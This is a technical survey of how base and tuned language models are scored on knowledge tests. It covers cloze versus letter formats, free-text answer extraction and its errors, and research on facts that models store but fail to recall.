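OLMES scores every model both by cloze and by letter, and reports the higher result. Gu and colleagues reason that weak models can't use the letters, while cloze scoring underestimates strong models. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest of their 15 models scored near chance by letter but above it by cloze.

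### How cloze scoring understates stronger models

Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge scores and listed them alongside their own. In the table below, the cloze scores come from Hugging Face's leaderboard and the letter scores from Meta, both with 25 solved examples.

| Base model | Cloze, leaderboard | Letter, Meta | OLMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1% | 53.7% | 54.2% (cloze) |
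| Llama 2 13B | 59.4% | 67.6% | 67.3% (letter) |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.2% | 78.6% | 79.3% (letter) |

Llama 3 8B is less than a point ahead of Llama 2 13B when scored by cloze, but 11 points ahead when scored by letter. The number of solved examples can't explain the difference, because the leaderboard and Meta used the same number. The gap between the two methods is even larger for Llama 3 70B, which scored 69.0% by cloze and 93.7% by letter in Gu and colleagues' own tests.

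Cloze scoring probably loses many of these points because the model can't compare the options or tell whether the question calls for "iron", "metal" or "iron and nickel". But seeing the options also lets a model eliminate bad ones, so a letter score may reflect some test-taking skill as well as stored facts. On MMLU, cloze scoring removes the advantage of newer models.

The OLMES rule of reporting the higher score slightly rewards luck, especially when both scores are near chance, and can result in two models being compared on different formats. Llama 2 13B leads Llama 2 7B by 13 points under OLMES, with the larger model scored by letter and the smaller one by cloze. When the leaderboard scored both by cloze, the lead was 6 points. Anyone who wants to know how much more the larger model knows needs both sets of scores.

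### Which questions suit which format

Even a model that usually handles answer letters well can do badly with them on some tests. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats on 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, using eight tests and no solved examples. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Test | Letter | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 89.1% | 62.6% |
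| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande | 58.1% | 65.6% |

The five tests on which models score higher by letter consist of questions, many of which make sense only with the options in view. In HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, the model has to continue a text, which is much closer to pretraining. The same 22 models averaged 89% by letter on ARC-Easy, so a low letter score on HellaSwag doesn't show that a model is generally unable to use letters.

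The table probably makes cloze scoring look worse than it is on the science tests. Lee and colleagues divided by token count on every test, including those where PMI works better. Their 22 models averaged 43.9% on OpenBookQA by cloze, barely more than the 42.8% that Holtzman and colleagues got from a small GPT-3 with PMI. The newer models probably know more science than that small difference suggests.

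Solved examples mostly helped whichever format suited the test less, but even ten examples often failed to close the gap between formats. Gu and colleagues used five examples and found that their strongest base models scored about as well on HellaSwag in the letter format as in the cloze format. The gap therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the test.

Lee and colleagues also trained a small classifier to choose a format for each question. Training it on their own rules, such as using cloze scoring for unfinished sentences, usually gave worse results than using one format for the whole test. Training it on the formats that had worked for a given model on training questions raised average scores by 5.7 to 7.4 points on the three continuation tests and changed them much less on the others.

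These gains may be misleading because the classifier's input includes the index of the answer, apparently the correct one. The classifier could learn to choose the letter format whenever the correct letter is the one the model tends to output anyway. For example, Qwen3 0.6B rose from 53% to 81% on WinoGrande, which has two options per question. If a model always outputs "A", using the letter format when A is correct and cloze scoring otherwise would give about 76% (half of 100% plus half of 53%) without any new ability.

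### Following a model through training

Cloze scoring is most useful early in pretraining. Gu and colleagues tracked the MMLU scores of Olmo 1.7 7B, which had failed the colour task early in its training. Its letter score stayed at chance for roughly the first 400 billion training tokens, while its cloze score was already improving. After that, the letter score overtook the cloze score, which levelled off.

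Developers use such early scores to decide what data to train on. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) compared ways of cleaning web text in nine languages. They trained models of 1.46 billion parameters on different versions of the data and scored them by cloze, since letter scores would have been random at that stage. For harder tests, such as translated versions of MMLU, they used PMI.

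On most other tests they divided by the number of tokens, which they could do because all their models used the same tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. They found that an average Telugu word takes about two tokens with the tokenizer of the multilingual model Bloom and ten with Llama 3's. The number of characters doesn't depend on the tokenizer, so dividing by it is usually safer for comparing models from different developers.

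*Toward Stable and Consistent Evaluation Results* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduced BOSE, a set of methods for testing base models. For multiple-choice questions, BOSE omits the list of options, joins each answer to the question as if filling in a blank, and picks the answer with the lowest perplexity. Perplexity falls as the average log-probability per token rises, so this method is closely related to per-token cloze scoring.

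They used Kendall's tau to check whether the scores rose steadily during training. Across all pairs of a model's checkpoints (copies saved during training), tau is the share in which the later checkpoint scored higher minus the share in which it scored lower. A tau of 1 means the score always rose, and −1 means it always fell.

For models with 1 billion parameters, fill-in-the-blank scoring raised tau from 0.637 to 0.845 on MMLU and from 0.382 to 0.778 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version. If there are no ties, the later of two checkpoints scored higher on MMLU-Pro about 89% of the time instead of 69%. Tau rose in five of the six comparisons and fell in the other, from 0.941 to 0.893 on a Chinese test. A score that rises steadily is easier to use, but the rise could reflect growing fluency as much as growing knowledge.

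### Which setup gives the clearest signal

The most thorough comparison so far is *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026). They used 26 models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. Models for the same language differed only in their training data. They tested checkpoints on 80 tasks while varying eight evaluation choices, including the format, the normalisation and the number of solved examples.

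They judged each setup on whether its scores rose during training, were clearly above chance, and ranked the models consistently across checkpoints. They then compared setups that differed in a single choice and counted how often each option did better. They repeated this with three larger models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each.

| Choice | Win rate, 2-billion models | Win rate, larger models |
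|---|---|---|
| Cloze format | 76% | 61% |
| Letter format | 20% | 38% |
| Probability of the correct answer | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |

Measuring the probability of the correct answer works well for small models because it captures gradual progress, while accuracy doesn't change until the correct answer overtakes all the others. Giving five solved examples worked better than giving none at both scales. Dividing by the number of characters was slightly better for the small models, with a win rate of 55%. PMI separated the small models from chance well, but its scores rose least reliably during training.

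Letters were much more useful with larger models, winning 71% of the comparisons on consistent ranking, up from 33% with smaller ones, though cloze scores still rose more steadily. These findings are compatible with the OLMES results because Gu and colleagues chose the format that gives a finished model its highest score, whereas Qian and colleagues looked for the one that best tracks a model during training. The evidence on formats is fairly narrow, since Qian and colleagues could compare them only in Finnish and Norwegian, and three larger models allow few comparisons of rankings.

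The choice of setup can determine which training data looks best. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models under two setups, and Kendall's tau between the rankings was −0.6. If there were no ties, the two rankings put 12 of the 15 pairs of models in opposite order. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a collection of web text, ranked first under one setup and last under the other. Two models trained on machine-translated text moved from the bottom to the top.

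This reversal can't be attributed to the change of format alone, because the setups differed in other ways. One used cloze scoring, raw log-probabilities and accuracy, while the other used letters, log-probabilities divided by the number of characters, and the probability of the correct answer. They also rescaled and averaged the task scores differently. Still, combining letters with answer probability looks risky for such small models. A model that has learned only that some letter comes next will give the correct letter a fairly high probability, along with all the wrong ones. The second setup may therefore have partly ranked the models by how likely they were to produce any letter.

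## Answers in free text: solved examples, stopping and output format

Letter scoring and cloze scoring both need a list of options, but many factual questions don't come with one. The model then has to write its answer, and a program has to find that answer in the text and compare it with the expected one. If the question is "What is the capital of Germany?" and the program accepts only "Berlin", a base model that knows the answer can lose the point at any of four steps.

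| Step | What the model might write | Why it gets no credit |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring the task | "What is the capital of France? What is the capital of Spain?" | It continues a list of questions |
| Writing the answer | "It is Berlin" | Two extra words spoil the match |
| Stopping | "Berlin", then a question about France and the answer "Paris" | The text goes on after the answer |
| Extraction | The same text as in the row above | A program that takes the last answer finds "Paris" |

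These losses multiply. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers on a test, attempts 90% of the questions, uses the accepted form in 80% of its attempts and stops in time in 70% of those. If the failures are independent of one another and of what the model knows, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 30%. Free-text scoring has no floor at chance level, unlike a comparison of letters, so a model that never writes text the program accepts scores zero.

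### Running on after the answer

A model ends its text by producing a special end-of-text token, so stopping is a prediction it can get wrong. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, prove that each step of generation is equivalent to first choosing whether to stop and then, if the text continues, choosing the next token. In pretraining, the end token normally comes after a whole document, and few documents end right after one quiz answer. After a base model answers "Berlin", it may well be more likely to write another question than to stop.

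A training mistake at Baidu shows how far a model's score can fall when it doesn't stop after answering. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) continued a model's pretraining and saw its scores rise on nearly every test, but its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from about 47% to 25.1%. The model often wrote the right answer and then kept writing. They found that the training had ignored errors in predicting the end-of-text token. When they corrected this and kept the data the same, the score was 66.4%. Anyone who saw only the first result would probably have concluded that the model had become worse at reasoning.

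Testers usually prevent running on with a stop string, a piece of text at which the software cuts the model off. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) uses stop strings because some models, base models in particular, tend to go on to further questions. A badly chosen stop string can lose answers. If the software stops at the first line break, a model that begins with an empty line is cut off before it answers.

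Base models can also write too little. Cheng and colleagues note that base models often give shorter responses than tuned models, which can lose points on questions that ask for several facts.

### What solved examples repair

Few-shot prompting helps at several of these steps. If the prompt begins with five solved questions about capitals, the model can infer that it is continuing a quiz, that each answer is a bare city name, and that a new line starting with "Question:" comes next. The last pattern encourages the model to write another question after its answer, but that question predictably starts with "Question:", so the tester can use it as the stop string.

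For written answers, BOSE, the set of methods that Luan and colleagues designed for base models, uses what they call a light-instruction prompt, which contains almost no instructions. They argue that heavier prompting may confuse a base model because it has had no instruction tuning. Each solved example starts with "Problem:", continues with "Solution: let's think step by step" and the worked steps, and ends with "The final answer is" and the answer in a fixed notation. The new problem follows in the same layout with the solution left blank, and the software stops the model if it writes "Problem:" again.

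They compared this prompt with the kind testers normally give tuned models, testing each with and without solved examples. The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests and one logic test.

| Base model | Usual prompt, no examples | Usual prompt, examples | Light prompt, no examples | Light prompt, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | 12.1% | 15.8% | 36.9% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 7.0% | 23.0% | 23.9% | 52.5% |
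| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.5% | 36.0% | 46.4% | 60.5% |

Llama and Gemma needed both the examples and the lighter wording. Results for the larger Llama-3.1-70B suggest that many of the lost points had little to do with mathematical ability. With the usual prompt and solved examples, it scored 67.8% on CMath and 2.8% on the Chinese version of MGSM, although both are sets of school-level word problems in Chinese. With the light prompt and solved examples, it scored 76.1% and 59.6%. A model that solves two thirds of one set is very unlikely to fail almost all of the other, so the 2.8% must mostly reflect the prompt or how the answer was extracted.

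Qwen2.5-72B is an exception. It did well without examples, and adding them to the usual prompt lowered its average by more than 22 points. These figures, from Luan and colleagues, contradict their claim that examples always help when the template stays the same.

The light prompt also made base scores a better guide to tuned scores. Across six Llama base models and their tuned versions, Kendall's tau between the two rankings rose from 0.41 to 0.78 on average. Assuming no ties, this means the rankings agreed on about 89% of pairs, up from 71%. For 16 checkpoints that Luan and colleagues trained, tau rose only from 0.07 to 0.26. All these tests require worked solutions, so the gains may well be smaller for a question like the one about Berlin.

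Examples can't supply a missing fact, and they take up space in the prompt. A tester can instead train a short sequence of input vectors, called a soft prompt, to teach the model the output format.

### Scoring form and content separately

When a written answer is marked wrong, the result is easier to interpret if the tester measures form and content separately. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) does this with 9,045 questions that each require a list of three to ten facts. One asks which films won South Africa's Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022. The model has to write a numbered list, with bullets under each item if the question also asks for details such as a year or a result.

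The format score is the share of items with the right structure, and it is zero if the list has fewer than three items. For the content score, a program extracts the items and pairs them with those in the reference list. A second language model then judges each pair. The result is an F1 score, which is high only if the tested model lists most of the right items and few wrong ones.

Most of the models in the study are tuned, but three are base models. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave the base models five solved examples and gave the tuned versions of those models none. The table shows the content scores and the share of replies with no format error.

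| Model | Content, base | Content, tuned | No format error, base | No format error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.1% | 16.0% | 43.6% | 53.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 4.9% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 55.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 8.6% | 13.4% | 42.5% | 49.8% |

They chose this mismatch on purpose, arguing that without examples a base model's score would reflect both missing knowledge and a failure to understand the requested format. That is a good reason to give base models examples, but it doesn't support their further claim that the comparison isolates the effect of training, because the tuned models had more training and were also given no examples.

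The mismatch matters most for the format results. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that tuning improves format only marginally, but the examples gave the base models much of what tuning would otherwise supply. We would therefore expect a small gap even if tuning taught a lot about format. For content, the mismatch probably favours the base models, yet the tuned models still did better. The gap might be wider if the tuned models had also been given examples, although Qwen2.5-72B's results under BOSE show that examples don't help every model.

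The content score also depends on the answer's format. In one example, a model lists three undefeated college basketball teams and correctly gives their tournament results in a sentence after the list. The scorer marks all three results wrong because they aren't in the list. It also treats any later numbered line as part of the answer, so a model that went on to write another question with its own list would lose points for wrong items.

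Gemma's base model wrote no list in 13.9% of its replies, compared with 2.0% for the tuned model. If those replies had been as accurate as the rest, the two models' content scores would have been about 10.6% and 16.3%. Missing lists therefore explain little of the gap. Other format errors may explain more. In 15.6% of its replies, the base model used bullets under some items but not others, which the tuned model almost never did.

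Even so, the gap in content may not reflect a difference in stored facts. The tuned Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B rose from 13.4% to 18.2% when it could reason before answering. That 4.8-point gain, with the same weights, equals its lead over the base model. Testing both versions with and without examples would at least separate the effect of the prompt from that of training.

### How tuned models lose credit

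Tuned models also lose credit for correct answers, sometimes because a tester scores them with a method designed for base models. Suppose a tuned model replies to the question about Earth's core with "Sure! The answer is (B) iron." At the first token, most of the probability is on "Sure". A tester who compares the answer letters at that point ranks them by the little probability that remains, which may have little to do with the answer that follows.

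Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, told four tuned models to answer MMLU questions with a single letter. They then compared the most probable letter at the first token with the answer each model wrote. The two differed in 10.2% of cases for Mistral 7B and 56.8% for Gemma 7B. Mistral's accuracy was about the same by either method (53.2% and 53.6%), but Gemma scored 30.2% by first token, barely above chance, and 50.8% by written answer.

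Part of the problem is that the letter may not be the first token. Llama 2 models start with a space, and Gemma usually starts with "Answer:". Checking the second or third token instead made the results only slightly more stable. When Wang and colleagues reordered the options, written answers changed less than answers read from a single token, except for Mistral, where the two methods were equally stable. Some of the letter bias in earlier tests of tuned models may therefore come from reading the letter off the wrong token.

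Reading the written answer doesn't help if the scorer is too strict. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) gave 20 tuned models MMLU questions and told them to reply with only the label of the right option. A reply counted only if it matched that label exactly. Only the labels changed between versions of the test, from letters to numbers or Roman numerals.

| Tuned model | A, B, C, D | 1, 2, 3, 4 | I, II, III, IV |
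|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion parameters | 0.0% | 64.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 29.1% | 65.4% | 2.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 70.4% | 70.8% | 67.9% |
| Average of 20 models | 42.2% | 63.1% | 32.6% |

Phi-3 scored 64.4% with numbers, so it has much of the knowledge that the test requires. It scored zero with letters, which is far below chance, so ignorance can't explain the result. A common error across the models was to reply with a number when the prompt asked for a letter or a Roman numeral. When Lim and Lim also accepted numbers, the number of models that gave usable replies more than 80% of the time rose from 7 to 13.

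On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model replied with an acceptable letter only 15% of the time and scored 8.4%, so more than half of its acceptable replies were right. With numbers instead of letters, almost all its replies were acceptable and it scored 39.4%, so the strict scorer had evidently rejected many correct answers.

Three solved examples raised this model's share of acceptable letters from 15% to 79% and its score to 34.9%. Even with the examples, the smaller Phi-3 still almost never gave an acceptable letter. Across all 20 models, the average share rose from 51% to 58%, which was not statistically significant. The habit may come partly from pretraining. In ten comparisons between base models and their tuned versions, tuning raised average accuracy in nine but reduced sensitivity to the choice of labels in only five.

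Lim and Lim see these failures as a fundamental weakness in following simple instructions. That seems too strong for tuned models in general, since Qwen 7B had little trouble and all the models ran in a compressed, 4-bit form. Exact-match scoring is a reasonable test of whether a model will work with software that needs a bare "B", but a poor test of whether it knows what Earth's core is made of.

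### Finding the answer in the text

A less strict scorer can search the reply for common answer patterns or use another language model to extract the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) compared both methods with first-token probabilities and human readers. They gave eight tuned models questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, and had people identify the chosen option in 1,000 replies. The pattern search tried 18 patterns in order, such as "Answer: B" and "correct answer is (B)". The language model was xFinder, which is trained to extract answers.

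The table shows agreement with the human readers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Here, 100 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Free reply | Reasoning first | Fixed format requested | Five solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 74.7 | not tested | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| 18 patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
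| Another human reader | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

All the methods worked well when the prompt requested a fixed format or included solved examples. With examples, the patterns failed to find an answer in only 0.8% of replies. This is much better than Lim and Lim's result with examples, probably in part because the 18 patterns accept many replies that an exact match would reject.

Pattern matching did worse when models wrote freely. It found no answer in 5.5% of free replies and 8.2% of those with reasoning, and these missing answers affected the conclusions. With pattern matching, average accuracy was 57.6% when models reasoned first and 57.7% with a fixed format, so reasoning first seemed to bring no benefit. With xFinder, the figures were 60.3% and 58.0%.

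Patterns can also cause a wrong answer to be marked correct. As written, one of the 18 matches "Answer:" followed by any capital letter. If a model responded to the question about Earth's core with "Answer: Basalt", this pattern would extract "B", the letter for the correct answer, iron.

A language model used to extract answers handles unusual phrasing better, but it can extract an answer from a reply that has no valid one. In one reply, a model explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then concluded "Answer: B. Africa". Human readers treated such contradictory replies as having no valid answer, while xFinder tended to pick a letter. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies of this kind, and the larger version of xFinder recognised only 1.9% of them as invalid.

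A judge that sees the reference answer is less likely to make this error. The judge in ListQA compares each item with the reference and accepts "NE Patriots" for "New England Patriots". It agreed with human graders on 92.8% of 3,313 items, compared with 89.3% for a rule based on shared words, and gave slightly lower scores than the human graders did. Those items came from three strong tuned models, so the figures may not hold for a base model's messier replies.

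The most worrying error for tests of knowledge is that an extractor can answer the question itself. Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder replies that listed all the options and said that one was correct, without saying which. The larger version of xFinder should have rejected every reply, but on MMLU-Redux it assigned a letter to 58.9% of them, and 68.2% of those letters were right. A model that never chose an option would therefore have scored about 40%. This error is especially likely with base models because they sometimes respond to a question by listing its options.

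## Facts a model has read but cannot produce when asked

The failures covered so far, such as picking the wrong letter or running on after the answer, happen when the model states its answer, and a better prompt or a little tuning can often fix them. A model can also fail earlier, by learning a fact only as a sequence of words that it can't retrieve from a question. It might complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with the right town but fail to answer a question about his birthplace, even after tuning on thousands of other questions.

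Models trained on web text are poorly suited to studying this failure because their training data may already contain the test questions. Using invented facts is one way to avoid this problem.

### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. Each biography had six sentences, one per fact, such as "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ." They trained a small model from scratch on everyone's biographies, tuned it on questions about half the people, and tested it on questions about the other half. The model could learn the answers to the test questions only from the biographies. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

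| Biographies in pretraining | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person, fixed sentence order | 9.7% |
| Five per person, varied wording, fixed order | 41% |
| Five per person, one wording, shuffled sentences | 70% |
| Five per person, varied wording, shuffled sentences | 96.6% |

Format can't explain the 9.7% accuracy, because the model had learned how to answer such questions. After full tuning, its answers about the first half of the people were nearly perfect. It had also memorised the biographies, predicting the first token of each fact more than 99% of the time. Forgetting isn't a good explanation either, because accuracy rose only slightly when Allen-Zhu and Li froze the original weights and trained small additions to them. A model more than five times larger failed too, even after 1,350 passes over the biographies. Cloze scoring probably wouldn't help, since it also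 starts from the question.

The one partial exception was the birth date, which always came straight after the name. The model got 33% of the birth date questions right, and those correct answers account for more than half of the 9.7% average.

### Where the model stores a fact

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li fed biographies to the pretrained models and trained probes on the internal state just before each fact. For example, they tested whether a probe could predict the person's employer from the state right after the name, then from the state at later points in the text.

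With one fixed biography per person, the employer probe scored about 2%, roughly chance, until the word immediately before the employer, where it rose to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on October 2, 1996, who studied communications at MIT, works at Meta" rather than "Anya Briar Forger works at Meta". A question includes only the name, so it lacks most of the details the model had linked to the employer.

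With five varied and shuffled biographies, the probes predicted all six facts almost perfectly before the text mentioned any of them. Shuffling plausibly has this effect because the employer sometimes comes first, and the model can then predict it only from the name.

A second kind of probe received only the name. Its accuracy closely tracked question accuracy across the training sets, which supports the idea that question tuning works when pretraining has tied the facts to the name. The probes slightly adjusted the model's input layer, so they don't measure an entirely unmodified model.

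Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the pretraining data and tuned the model on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people, who still had only one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text instead didn't help. The model seems to learn from the celebrities a way of storing biographical facts, which it also uses for the original people.

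This may be why large models can answer questions about obscure things. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested tuned Olmo 2 models, whose training data is public, on things whose names appeared exactly once in that data. On four-option questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.6% and the 32-billion-parameter model 68.2%, far above the 25% expected by chance. The search matched exact names, so it would have missed other spellings, and picking an answer from a list is easier than producing one. Still, a single mention is evidently often enough for a model trained on a lot of varied text to pick the right answer.

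### Questions before documents

Mixing questions into pretraining can also help a model produce facts it has read. When Allen-Zhu and Li did this with questions about half the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with one fixed biography each. With more realistic biographies written by a language model, it scored 77.7%. The mix was unusual, with four question entries for every biography, and accuracy rose with the share of questions. During training, the model first learned facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies, which Allen-Zhu and Li compare to studying to pass a test.

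Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, tried a similar idea on Llama 2, which had already been trained on a large part of the web. They collected Wikipedia articles about 2023, whose contents were mostly new to the model. They used some of the film articles and their questions as tuning data, and tested the model on questions about 256 other film articles. The table shows the share of answers that were exact matches.

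| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| New articles | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| Articles, then questions (the usual order) | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Articles and questions all mixed together | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Questions mixed with their articles, then new articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

After training in the usual order, the 7B model could not produce most of the answers, even though it had learned to predict nearly every token in the articles. When given the article, the same model got 72.2% under the same strict scoring (last row). This puts a rough limit on how much format matters, so a large part of the gap between 30.3% and 72.2% must come from failing to retrieve the facts.

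Adding an initial phase of questions alone raised the 7B model's score to 48.1%, 17.8 points above the usual order. The method in the fifth row raised the 70B model's score by 16.3 points. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a model stores facts in a more usable way if it first learns how people will ask for them.

The order of questions and articles is only part of the explanation. The 7B model scored only 28.6% after training on questions alone and then on the new articles, one point more than with the articles alone. The 70B model gained eight points. The large gains came when the model also saw each practice question together with the article that answered it. With this pairing, order mattered a lot in one arrangement (38.2% with the question before its article, 27.2% with it after) and much less in another (45.9% against 43.2%).

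The method also works across subjects. After practice on articles about other topics, the 7B model scored 36.9% on the film questions, compared with 23.6% when trained in the usual order.

Instruction tuning after training on the documents helped Llama 2 a little but barely helped Allen-Zhu and Li's model, which was trained on only one biography per person. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 had already learned some question-answering skill from the questions and answers in its pretraining data. The invented biographies are therefore an extreme case, and a typical base model should fall somewhere between these two models.

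### The direction of a fact

A next-token predictor learns to predict later text from earlier text, so its recall of a fact can also depend on the order in which the fact was written. A model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig, yet fail when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Researchers call this the reversal curse. When testing for it, swapping the two names doesn't always give a valid question, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. For example, "Earth's core is mostly iron" becomes "iron is mostly Earth's core", which is false.

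*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes models' failure to recall facts in reverse to the order of the training text, rather than to a failure to understand inverse relations such as parent and child. In its tests with controlled training data, models trained on both orders had nearly identical forward and reverse accuracies.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how common such failures are in 13 released models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and defined two terms by the models' behaviour:

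- A model *encodes* a fact if it usually gives the right answer after reading the original passage up to that point, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question.
- A model *knows* a fact if it usually gives the right answer to all four test questions: two wordings in the original direction and two in reverse.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer immediately. Increasing model size mostly improved encoding. The share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 23% in the largest, while failures to recall encoded facts became more common.

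These definitions widen the gap, because encoding requires only one success out of two, while knowing requires four out of four. If a model had an independent 93% chance of passing each of the four questions, it would pass them all only 75% of the time. The original passage, which averages 116 words, might also help a model guess. But on questions in the original direction alone, GPT-5 missed 17% of the facts it encoded, so the strict definition of knowing can't explain the whole gap.

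GPT-5 missed 26% in the reverse direction. But when the answers were listed as options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, so the models could often recognise a name they couldn't produce. A multiple-choice test may therefore reveal facts that an open question misses, if the base model can answer with option letters.

Gemini-3-Pro also often failed to recall rare facts that it had encoded. It encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read Wikipedia pages in the sample and 99.5% of those from the most-read pages. But it directly recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

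Changing the wording of the question made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. Allen-Zhu and Li varied the wording of the training text instead, so their findings don't contradict this result. The web probably states many Wikipedia facts in several ways, which may be why rephrasing the question has little effect on recall. More unusual requests could still affect it. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that different parameters support the same fact in different tasks.

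Some models are built to write intermediate text before answering, which is often called thinking. Thinking let these models recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Since the questions need no chain of deductions, Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has stored. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that thinking brings out answers to simple questions that are otherwise practically unreachable, but that inventing a false fact along the way makes a wrong final answer more likely. Models don't necessarily use thinking well to recall facts by default, but *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, can improve this.

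### Measuring knowledge that a model does not express

Other researchers look for unexpressed facts inside the model. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question they collect many candidate answers, form every pair of a right and a wrong one, and compute:

K = pairs with the right answer ranked higher / all pairs

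The result depends on the method used to rank the answers. Measures of *external* knowledge use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer or of judging it correct when asked. Measures of *internal* knowledge can use the model's hidden states, which the researchers read with a probe. If K is clearly higher for the internal measure than for every external measure they tried, they count the difference as hidden knowledge.

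One example is the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW has an engine also called the B58, which evidently misled Gemma 2 9B when it was asked who produces the Volvo B58.

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
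| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks every pair correctly, so the internal K is 1, even though the probe gives "Volvo Buses" less than an even chance of being right and "Volvo" only 8%.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three tuned models on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the correct one if the model hadn't produced it. Internal K was higher than external K in all 12 combinations of model and question type, with an average relative gap of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, mostly because Llama was good at judging answers when asked.

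For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. This figure fell to 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required that no correct variant appeared and that the answer's probability was below 1%. Sampling more answers is therefore an unreliable way to find out what a model has stored.

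### From "a probe can read it" to "the model knows it"

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with a stored fact. For instance, the signal may already be visible in the model's output. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small tuned model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the model answered "YES" every time, so it scored 50%. A probe on its hidden states scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one in 96% of pairs, which looks like hidden knowledge.

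But the difference between the model's own probabilities for "YES" and "NO" also ranked 89% of pairs correctly. The model always gave "YES" the higher probability, so its answer never changed. When Villuri and colleagues required a larger lead before counting an answer as "YES", accuracy rose to 81%. Giving the model four solved examples had almost the same effect. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities shrank to less than one point.

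That mechanism can't account for the results of Gekhman and colleagues, who compared the probe with output probabilities. A constant lean towards "correct" raises the score of every candidate answer to a question without changing their order. Ranking answers within a question also addresses an objection from *Masked by Consensus* (2026), which notes that hidden states contain features of the question, such as its subject, that any model could pick up. Those features may reveal that a question is easy, but they are the same for every candidate answer.

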